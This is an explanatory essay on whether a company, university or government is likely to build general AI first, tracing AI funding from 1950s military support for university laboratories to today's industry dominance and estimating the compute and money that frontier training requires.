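# Companies, universities or the military: who has the money and computing power to build general AI

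## The question and the argument behind it

General AI is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Three kinds of organisation might build it first: a company, a university, or a government, including its armed forces. Most people who have put numbers on the question expect a company. On the forecasting site Metaculus, MaxR, in *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, asked whether the first builders would belong to a university, and by late 2025 the 92 people who had answered put the chance at 4%. Companion questions gave a for-profit company 89%, a government project 10% and a non-profit 10%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because each comes from a separate question.)

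The answer matters because the builder makes the early decisions about what the system is for, how much to publish about it, how long to test it before use, and who owns what it earns. A company has customers and shareholders to satisfy and commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. Universities usually publish their work. A military laboratory can classify everything, including the system's existence.

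None of these is an obviously good choice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares possible Western builders and finds that companies have a legitimacy problem, because a private actor would make decisions affecting all of humanity with little guarantee of sharing the benefits. A national project has a similar problem, because one country would decide for everyone. The paper ranks a national project highest on security against theft or leaks and a company lowest, with a joint project of US allies in between.

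A dispute in February 2026 showed, on a small scale, why it matters who builds general AI. The Pentagon demanded that the American company Anthropic give the military unrestricted access to its Claude models, and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts, and gave up federal and defence revenue to keep its limits on military use. If a defence laboratory had trained Claude, nobody outside the armed forces could have refused.

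### What counts as general AI

Researchers disagree substantively about what general AI is. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires it to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper uses a theory from human intelligence testing to divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are a choice, and in some ways an odd one, because a system that could never retain anything new could still score 90%.

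François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, instead defines intelligence as efficiency in learning unfamiliar skills, so a system that does well only because it has seen a lot of similar material would earn little credit. Google DeepMind grades systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares such definitions and concludes that they measure different quantities, so more test results will not reconcile them. He also points out that whoever sets the definition determines when someone can announce success, and that the announcement can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation.

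Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained a clause that would take effect when AGI arrived, and that a fixed term has since replaced it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that AGI was now more of a spiritual concept for the company. The removal of the clause may have made that easier to say.

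Brockman was speaking at the release of GPT-6 Astra, and he also said of it, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, went further, saying, "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The society's own evidence shows that a system's score can vary widely with the software used to test it. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

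Researchers outside OpenAI and Nvidia are just as divided. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says general AI arrived with the first large language models, which could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

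The dispute over whether general AI has arrived has limited bearing on who builds it. The people who think it has arrived all point to large language models, and companies trained the leading ones, so if they are right, a company has already built it. Otherwise, it is still undecided who will build it first, and a more demanding definition leaves more time for a university or a government to catch up.

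The best observable stand-in for general AI is the frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from companies. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found in late October that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on its index, with Google next. Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run. A month later, the order at the top depended on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page ranks that Anthropic model first of 74, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks.

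A second term, notable model, is broader. The research group Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were widely cited, so a notable model need not be near the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 models from that list for 2025: 87 from industry, 5 from industry and universities together, 1 from a university alone and 2 from elsewhere. A classified military model would not appear on any of these lists.

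### Four meanings of "source"

The question of where general AI will come from can mean who had the ideas, who paid, who owns the computing power, or who controls the finished system, and these may each have a different answer.

Suppose a university professor publishes a new way to train models. A start-up uses it to train a model on chips rented from a large cloud company. The defence ministry pays for all of it under a contract that gives the ministry its own copy of the model to use as it sees fit. The start-up decides when training starts and stops, and keeps a copy to sell. A newspaper could accurately credit the model to the university, the start-up, the cloud company or the ministry.

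Real projects also mix sectors, so surveys record more than one attribute of each. GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, from 2017, recorded the type of institution behind each project and, separately, whether the project had military connections. A 2020 update found 72 projects across 37 countries, according to GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Many groups are therefore trying to build general AI, and the question is which will succeed first.

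*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that most AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, while a few companies, such as Meta, Google and Amazon, are large enough to own theirs.

Control is the hardest of the four to define. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study, offers a strict test. A project counts as led by the US government only if the government decides whether and when to start and stop training, acquires the final model, and can deploy it as it chooses. A company can still do all the engineering. A law that only required the company to hand over a copy of the model would not be enough. Nor would a presidential power to halt training, if the president never used it and the company kept the model. The ministry in the example would fail an equivalent test, even though it paid for everything,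 because the start-up decides when training starts and stops.

In ordinary speech, an organisation "builds" a model if it trains the model and is the first to control it. This definition is good enough for most purposes, as long as readers remember that the builder may be using another sector's ideas, money or machines.

### Compute and money

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. In a training run, software produces a model by processing large amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The size of a run is usually given in FLOP. One FLOP is an arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, is a measure of speed.

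The arithmetic for estimating a run is simple:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × fraction of that peak achieved × seconds of training

A run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would use about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips averaged 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). In petaFLOP, the unit of 10¹⁵ operations that Stanford HAI uses, that is about 350 billion. The leading developers have stopped publishing many of the details, so Epoch AI often has to estimate compute. It works from the hardware and how it was used, or counts operations from the model's design and training data. Where neither is possible, it infers compute from test scores, which is much rougher.

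Developers use computing power for failed experiments and for answering users' requests, as well as for final training runs. Some comparisons therefore count all the chips an organisation has, often in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s (a standard Nvidia chip) that would provide the same computing power.

Spending on lasting assets, such as chips, data centres and power equipment, is capital expenditure. Wages, electricity and rent are running costs. When an AI company rents chips from a cloud company, the cloud company records its purchase of the chips as capital expenditure and the AI company records the rent as a running cost, so adding the two together counts the same chips twice.

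Public money needs even more care, because a government programme produces a different figure at each stage. In the United States, the president first sends Congress a budget request, which is only a proposal. Congress then grants money through an appropriation, which comes after a separate step called authorization, according to a US Geological Survey glossary. A news report that Congress has "authorized" a sum for military AI may therefore describe money that no agency can yet spend.

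The next stage after the appropriation is the obligation, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) defines as a legally binding commitment. The Department of Defense incurs one when it signs a contract to buy equipment. Money that an agency doesn't obligate in time generally lapses. The last stage is the outlay, when the agency pays. Federal fiscal years run from October to September and are named for the year in which they end, so fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

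In a hypothetical programme, the president requests $10 billion, Congress appropriates $7 billion, and by the end of the year the agency has obligated $5 billion and paid out $2 billion. All four numbers are correct, so a writer can make the programme look large or small by choosing among them. Contracts also have a ceiling, the most the government could ever pay under them, which is often far above what it ends up committing. A contract ceiling or a budget request may never be spent in full, so neither is comparable to what a company has already spent.

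### The argument

The case for expecting a company to build general AI first has three premises:

1. Building general AI takes very large compute.
2. Companies command far more compute than universities or governments do.
3. Governments will neither match the companies nor take them over.

Therefore, a company is the likely source of general AI.

Versions of this argument are fairly common. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes most of it conditionally. If the cost of computing clusters and training runs grows to tens and then hundreds of billions of dollars, academic, start-up and open-source projects drop out, leaving only large technology companies, national governments and an allied project. In *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2019) reached the related result that only the most competitive teams enter the race. They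 modelled it mathematically as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its own research but only the winner collects the prize.

Neither work rules out governments, though, and a government can be a very competitive team if it wants to be. The claim that governments will neither match nor take over the companies therefore deserves the most scrutiny. To match the companies, a government would have to buy or rent comparable compute and find people who could use it. It would most likely do this through a national project, a government-led programme that pools money and compute to build general AI and is often likened to the Manhattan Project. To take over the companies, it would need legal power and political will, but not necessarily much new hardware.

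The other two premises could also be false. A training method that needs less computing power could let a university laboratory build general AI, and the size of a company's data centres would then matter much less. An organisation can also command compute, meaning it can direct how the compute is used, without owning it. If companies rented or donated enough of their chips to outsiders, general AI might be built by a different sector from the one that owned the compute.

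Someone who gives each of the three premises a 90% chance, and treats them as independent, gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, for all of them being true. If the conclusion follows from the premises, it is at least that probable, and may be more so, because a company could still come first if one premise were false. For instance, if general AI turned out to be cheap, companies would lose their advantage in computing power but would still employ many of the people trying to build it.

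The conclusion is also limited to who builds general AI and who holds the compute. The ideas could still have come from a university decades earlier, and a government could still pay part of the cost. The conclusion doesn't fully settle who controls the system either, because a government that never trains a model or nationalises a company can still use laws and contracts to limit what the company does with it.

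## How AI's main funders and builders changed, from the 1950s to now

Companies have led AI for only a small part of its history. From the 1960s to the 1990s, university laboratories did much of the leading research in the United States, and the Department of Defense paid for most of it.

Industry was involved from the start, though. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, traces AI to two papers on chess-playing machines that Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. In 1955 Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM joined two academics, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, in proposing a summer workshop on machine intelligence at Dartmouth College. The workshop received no government money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' salaries and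 expenses, and companies paid for their own people.

McCarthy thought IBM would probably pursue AI vigorously, but the company soon lost interest. An internal report from about 1960 recommended strongly against broad support for AI, and IBM continued only some work on chess and draughts.

### Military money for university laboratories

The armed forces were already paying for some of the best early work. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J.C. Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. Many people regard it as the first successful AI program. The Air Force paid for nearly all of the work through RAND, a think tank it had set up after the Second World War, and also paid for the team's computer. Newell and Simon carried on at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, mainly with money from the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research,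 the Navy's research funder.

These projects were small. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957, McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project after a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", and in return they helped supervise his mathematics students.

The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) opened an office for computing research. Its first head, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, wanted computers that people could work with directly. Among other projects, the office supported Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share one computer. Project MAC spent roughly $770,000 of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA also built up large AI groups at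 Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and in 1965 it gave Stanford extra money that paid for better computers.

The universities supplied the ideas and housed the machines, and the military paid. It is less clear who controlled the research. Licklider told his superiors that AI was essential to future command-and-control systems, but he defined the subject so broadly that McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could treat their research as free of any immediate application. This lasted for 10 to 15 years, during which the military could have insisted on more control over the research but chose not to.

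Federal funding suited AI because the field had nothing to sell. The National Research Council reports that federal money made up the vast majority of university research funds in computing, and argues that only such patient support could have sustained this long-term, risky research. It calls the returns "clearly enormous" but admits they are difficult to measure. IBM's early retreat makes the argument more believable, because the company had money, computers and some of the field's founders on its side, yet considered AI and decided against it.

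### Mansfield and Lighthill

The terms of military support tightened in 1969. Lawrence Roberts, the new head of ARPA's computing office, set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line, which he then had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress. The Vietnam War had made many people uneasy about the military's hold on academic science, and that same year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department's basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions.

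Some military support for basic research then fell quickly, but ARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly shrank, as the National Research Council points out. The main change was in who decided what the money was for, because the agency's managers now wanted interim reports and tangible results.

A speech recognition programme shows how the new regime worked. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, with a target of 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest and may have beaten the target, but nobody had settled the details of the test in advance. Some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency cancelled the planned second phase. Yet two Carnegie Mellon students, James and Janet Baker, had used the programme to develop a statistical method of recognising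 speech, and they later founded Dragon Systems. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984 and gave Dragon the first of several contracts in 1986. Dragon launched a successful dictation product in 1997, about 20 years after the original programme ended.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, to review the field. His 1973 report was sceptical of AI in general and especially critical of robotics. He suggested that older disciplines deserved the credit for AI's successes. The report led to severe cuts in funding for British university research (Work, *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, 2016). It also influenced the United States, where the Defense Department set up its own review panel, which raised some of the same doubts. DARPA then moved money from robotics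 to research with a stated military mission.

British AI researchers depended heavily on one public funder, so one unfavourable review could do a lot of damage. American researchers had a richer funder but depended on it almost as much.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Governments returned to AI in the 1980s with much larger plans. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project to build intelligent machines that could understand ordinary language. Machine translation was one of the main motives. The government spent more than ¥50 billion over ten years, about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. The project produced experimental parallel computers designed for logical reasoning, but no machine that understood language as people do. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) judge that the project contributed significantly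 to Japan's computing infrastructure but did not put Japan ahead of the United States, whose lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade.

The announcement of the Japanese project alarmed many members of Congress, and DARPA used their alarm to launch the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. This was a ten-year attempt to achieve machine intelligence by advancing chips, computer designs and AI software together. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, pictured a pyramid in which better chips would make better computers possible, and those computers would run better AI. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for products, so DARPA promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy.

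Strategic Computing cost $1,000,417,775.68, according to DARPA accounts that Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the programme supplied $115 million of the 1988 figure. About 60% of its money went to industry, whereas earlier AI programmes had relied mainly on universities.

DARPA's 1983 plan had mixed results. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded its goals, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. DARPA cancelled the pilot's assistant and the driverless vehicle, although Carnegie Mellon kept a related research vehicle running. A logistics program called DART helped the military plan its movements in the 1991 Gulf War, and some people involved said that it had repaid everything DARPA spent on AI during the programme. They had an interest in saying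 so, and nobody seems to have published the calculation. DARPA also helped to make massively parallel computers practical. These computers split a job among many processors working at once, but they proved very difficult to program for most tasks.

DARPA never achieved machine intelligence. It had counted on expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists, but these worked only in narrow areas, and no one managed to build a general version. Computer vision also fell well short of its goals. By the late 1980s DARPA had turned towards fast scientific computing, and it let Strategic Computing end in June 1993 without publicly explaining what had gone wrong.

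### Bad steering or immature methods?

These two programmes are the closest thing to a historical test of whether a government can steer AI towards general intelligence, and one interpretation is that they show it can't.

Roland and Shiman give plenty of evidence for that view. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing, none of which lasted long. Kahn wanted to follow the research wherever it led, Cooper wanted the promised products to guide the research, and their successors inherited both plans. DARPA had seven directors, one of them acting, during the programme's ten years, and budget crises in 1986 and 1987 cut the programme's funding partway through.

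Politics also hindered DARPA. In 1990 George H.W. Bush's administration removed the agency's director, Craig Fields, after he used agency money to support an American firm that was considering Japanese investors. The White House saw this as industrial policy. In 1993 congressional auditors criticised the agency for neglecting software and for buying few machines from rivals of its two favoured suppliers. One of those suppliers, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

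The other reading is that nobody could have built general AI with the methods of the time, however well they managed the work. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, leans toward this view, suggesting that it was too early for many of the goals. The best evidence for it is that companies failed too, which DARPA's turnover of directors can't explain. In the 1980s nearly every major American corporation had an AI group that used or studied expert systems, according to a textbook that Work quotes. Start-ups sold expensive computers designed for AI programs until cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed their market. By the 1990s, many businesses associated AI with exaggerated promises.

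The second reading better explains the main failure. The government got results where the methods were ready, as in speech recognition and logistics planning. Roland and Shiman's most general criticism is that no plan can coordinate components nobody has invented yet, and a company with a ten-year plan for machine intelligence would have faced the same problem.

A government could still fail now that the methods work, because rapid turnover, sudden budget cuts and disputes over favouritism could disrupt even a technically sound project. We also can't learn much from Strategic Computing about a laboratory run directly by the state, because DARPA gave its money to contractors and universities and did not try to build the machines itself. The history is therefore a warning about how governments manage research, but weak evidence that they can't build AI.

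In the late 1980s a movement called the new connectionism, which modelled computers on the brain's network of neurons, influenced Strategic Computing for a time. It had faded before the programme ended, but its approach later succeeded.

### Deep learning and the move to companies

Artificial neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units, and they learn from examples by adjusting the connections. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of units. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto used deep learning to win ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. The team trained its network on graphics processors, chips designed for video games. Google bought the team's small company the next year, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's three members, later helped found OpenAI.

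*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) treats the 2012 contest as the turning point, because few scientists had expected graphics processors to matter so much. Until then, most researchers used similar general-purpose computers and competed mainly on ideas. After that, groups with specialised chips had an advantage over equally clever groups without them. Companies could buy the chips, and the largest also held huge private collections of user data. Unlike IBM in 1960, they could also use the research immediately in products such as search.

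Large companies also recruited 180 faculty members from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to research by Gofman and Jin cited by Ahmed and Wahed. Some AI scientists earned millions of dollars a year, which few universities could match. Companies bought whole laboratories too. In 2014, Google acquired DeepMind, a London company, for between $400 million and $600 million. DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, at an estimated cost of $35 million. By comparison, the entire annual budget of Carnegie Mellon's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, was $90 million.

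Money and computing power moved to companies first, and control went with them. The ideas moved more slowly because most of the people who had them had trained at universities, and many still worked there.

OpenAI is the clearest case of an organisation that changed its form to pay for computing power. Its founders set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and announced that donors had pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars, largely for computing, and couldn't raise it as gifts. They created a for-profit arm that could take investment, with the first investors' returns capped at 100 times what they had put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing power.

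In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can sell ordinary shares but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board. It therefore still formally controls OpenAI, although investors supply most of the money. It is unclear how much that control would matter in a serious conflict with the investors.

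OpenAI's founders deliberately chose not to set up a company, but they changed their minds within four years because of the cost of computing. Although this is only one case, it bears directly on the argument that general AI will probably come from companies.

### Measuring the shift

Industry made just under half of the 2015 models on Epoch AI's list of notable models. By 2025 its share was 91.6%, or 87 of the 95 models Stanford HAI counted. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of them. Between 2014 and 2025 Google produced 191 notable models, while the most productive universities, Tsinghua and Stanford, produced 26 each.

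These figures depend on Epoch AI's definition of a notable model, which is one that set a new state of the art, has historical importance or is highly cited. An earlier study based on the same kind of list set the citation threshold at the top 10% of AI publications from the same period.

Each of these criteria could distort the comparison. Setting a new record often takes a lot of computing power, so the first criterion favours whoever has the most. A university team that invents a better training method but never trains a record-breaking model with it may not appear. Citations and historical importance take years to become clear, so models from 2025 have had far less time to qualify than those from 2015. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so the academic count for 2025 may rise. A company that releases several versions in a year can also be counted several times, as OpenAI was with its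 19.

Some omissions understate industry's share, because companies also have models that they never release. The bias would have to be very large to reverse the result. For industry's share in 2025 to fall to half, the list would have to be missing 79 models from outside industry.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, studied the quarter of 650 listed models that used the most computing power for their time. University laboratories made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams made around 81% in 2022. The study also drew on a list of notable models, so it isn't an independent check, but it shows that the shift was very large among the models most relevant to general AI.

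Ahmed and Wahed used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to estimate how the rise of deep learning changed who published at AI conferences. They used conferences in other parts of computer science as the comparison. They estimated that the largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they would have without deep learning, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked between 301 and 500 published 5 fewer.

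Like companies, the leading universities published more, often with companies as partners, while less prestigious universities lost ground. Universities probably still produce a substantial share of the ideas, even though companies now build nearly all the notable models.

### Two surveys of general AI projects

Most of these counts cover AI research in general. In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to find every active project that aimed at general AI, and identified 45. A follow-up, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72. The second team searched more widely, including in a database of start-ups and on the code-sharing site GitHub, and also used the results to revise the 2017 count.

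| Type of institution | 2017, first survey | 2017, revised | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Non-profit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

(Three projects in each 2017 column and four in 2020 count under two types, so the rows add up to more than the totals.)

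The jump from 11 private companies to 39 is mostly due to the wider search. The fair comparison is between the last two columns, where private companies rose from 32 to 39 and universities fell from 21 to 15. Several academic projects stopped because their leaders retired or moved to other work. The 2017 survey lists OpenAI as a non-profit, while the 2020 survey, reflecting its change of form, counts it as both a non-profit and a private company.

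Ten projects had military links in 2017 and nine in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted any link, including grants for basic research. Most of the links were of this kind, and American university groups were still receiving money from DARPA or the Office of Naval Research. A few projects did applied work, such as terrorism analysis for US defence agencies. The team found no sign that any military was pursuing general AI for major strategic purposes, but it used only public sources and could not determine whether 61 of the 72 projects had military links.

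Baum suggested that companies might come to dominate if long-term research on general AI also brought in short-term profits. They could then pay for the research out of sales and wouldn't need a patient patron like the ARPA of the 1960s. According to the 2020 survey, the growing number of private companies may be evidence that this was happening. But general enthusiasm for AI could have produced the same growth.

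The surveys excluded projects that worked only on deep learning unless the people behind them said they were trying to build general AI. Deep learning had grown so much that these projects would have far outnumbered the rest. But the leading candidates for general AI today are all products of deep learning, and many of the projects the surveys included followed other approaches and have had little influence since.

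The four largest projects in the 2020 survey were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic efforts in Switzerland to simulate the brain, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain at the end of 2024, and neither produced anything close to a frontier model. Google DeepMind and OpenAI make some of the strongest models in the world. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the third of the leading American developers, in 2021, after both surveys.

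Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that governments might matter mainly as regulators of private projects. Governments have also become customers. The Pentagon once paid for most American AI research. When it fell out with Anthropic over access in February 2026, it was using models that the company had trained largely for commercial buyers.

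## How far spending on compute decides who builds general AI

OpenAI's leaders may have been right that their own methods needed billions of dollars' worth of computing power, but wrong that everyone else's did too. OpenAI's change of corporate structure is therefore not enough to show that building general AI takes very large amounts of compute. Much of the additional support for that premise comes from scaling laws.

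### What more compute buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. A simple version is:

L = E + A ÷ Cᵇ

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers find E, A and b by training a series of smaller models and fitting a curve to the results.

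OpenAI researchers published an influential version in 2020. They left out E and found that b was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute lowered the error by about 11%. A developer that had spent $10 million on compute would have to raise its total spending to $100 million for the next 11% reduction, and to $1 billion for the one after that. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a developer can use cheap runs to forecast roughly how an expensive one will turn out, which makes it easier to ask investors for the money.

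The formula predicts a model's error on text, not the amount of compute that general AI needs. Nobody has a dependable way to predict from a fall in that error whether a model will gain a particular skill, let alone the ability to do most intellectual work. There is better evidence for the looser claim that more compute tends to produce more capable models. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI treats training compute as a useful proxy for capability because scores on standard tests have risen along with it.

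### From dollars to FLOP

A developer with a budget for hardware can use the earlier formula for the size of a run, putting dollars in place of chips:

total FLOP = hardware dollars × peak FLOP per second per dollar × seconds of training × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose the budget is $1 billion. Epoch AI puts the cost of Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent with the buildings and power equipment included, so $1 billion buys about 20,000. An H100 has a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, and each dollar therefore buys about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If the cluster runs for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, the result is:

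10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is a rough figure. The chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer that can train in that format could get up to twice as much computation. A badly organised run might reach only 20% of the chips' peak speed and so get half as much.

The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Newer runs are probably larger. Matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take about seven of these clusters, which would cost roughly $7 billion.

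Renting chips looks far cheaper than buying them. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. At that price, 20,000 chips for 100 days would cost between $72 million and $144 million, and a run the size of Grok 4 between about $500 million and $1 billion. The rental price is the fairer measure of what one run costs, because a buyer still has the chips afterward. Many governments could afford to rent chips for one run, but developing a frontier model takes more than one.

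### Experiments, failures and users

Before the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, developers test ideas on smaller models and discard most of them. They also use existing models to write synthetic training data, and they train some models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research computing costs went to this work. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed those costs in order to sell shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models, converted it to dollars and compared the result with the company's research computing costs.

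| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

On these figures, a developer needs between four and ten times the cost of its final runs for research and development alone. MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Without that family of models, it falls to about 12%. The table measures money, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap in computing operations is probably smaller. Three companies is a small sample, but it covers two countries and a large range of budgets, and final runs took a minority of the money each time.

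Developers also pay for inference, the computing used to serve users. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, which brought its total computing bill that year to about 14 times the cost of its final training runs. The bill reached $16.3 billion in 2025, according to the reports used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference that year. Anthropic leaned more towards research in 2025, spending $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, though Epoch AI calls those figures somewhat speculative.

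Anthropic's securities filing gives firmer totals. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports from the draft filing that compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, more than half of all operating expenses. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports from the public version of October 2026 that they cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, nearly four times as much as in the first half of 2025. Neither reported total separates the cost of research from the cost of serving users.

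A military laboratory wouldn't need to serve a billion users, so its compute bill could in principle be much smaller than OpenAI's, but it would have no customers to help pay it. Anthropic, by contrast, took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

A laboratory that sells nothing still needs compute for inference. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model attempts many tasks and software rewards the successful attempts, so the model has to produce a huge number of answers. Researchers also use AI agents to write and run their code. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. A shortage of inference compute would therefore increasingly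 limit a laboratory's research.

### The rising cost of the frontier

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The difference is mostly due to better chips, since a dollar buys about 49% more performance each year (3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2). If costs keep growing at 3.5-fold a year, an organisation that spends $100 million on a training run would need about $1.2 billion two years later to keep pace.

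Frontier training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around 2027. After that, training compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate for the largest training runs. Those runs must therefore be using a growing share of the world's AI chips. This can't continue forever, but while it does, there is room for fewer developers at the frontier.

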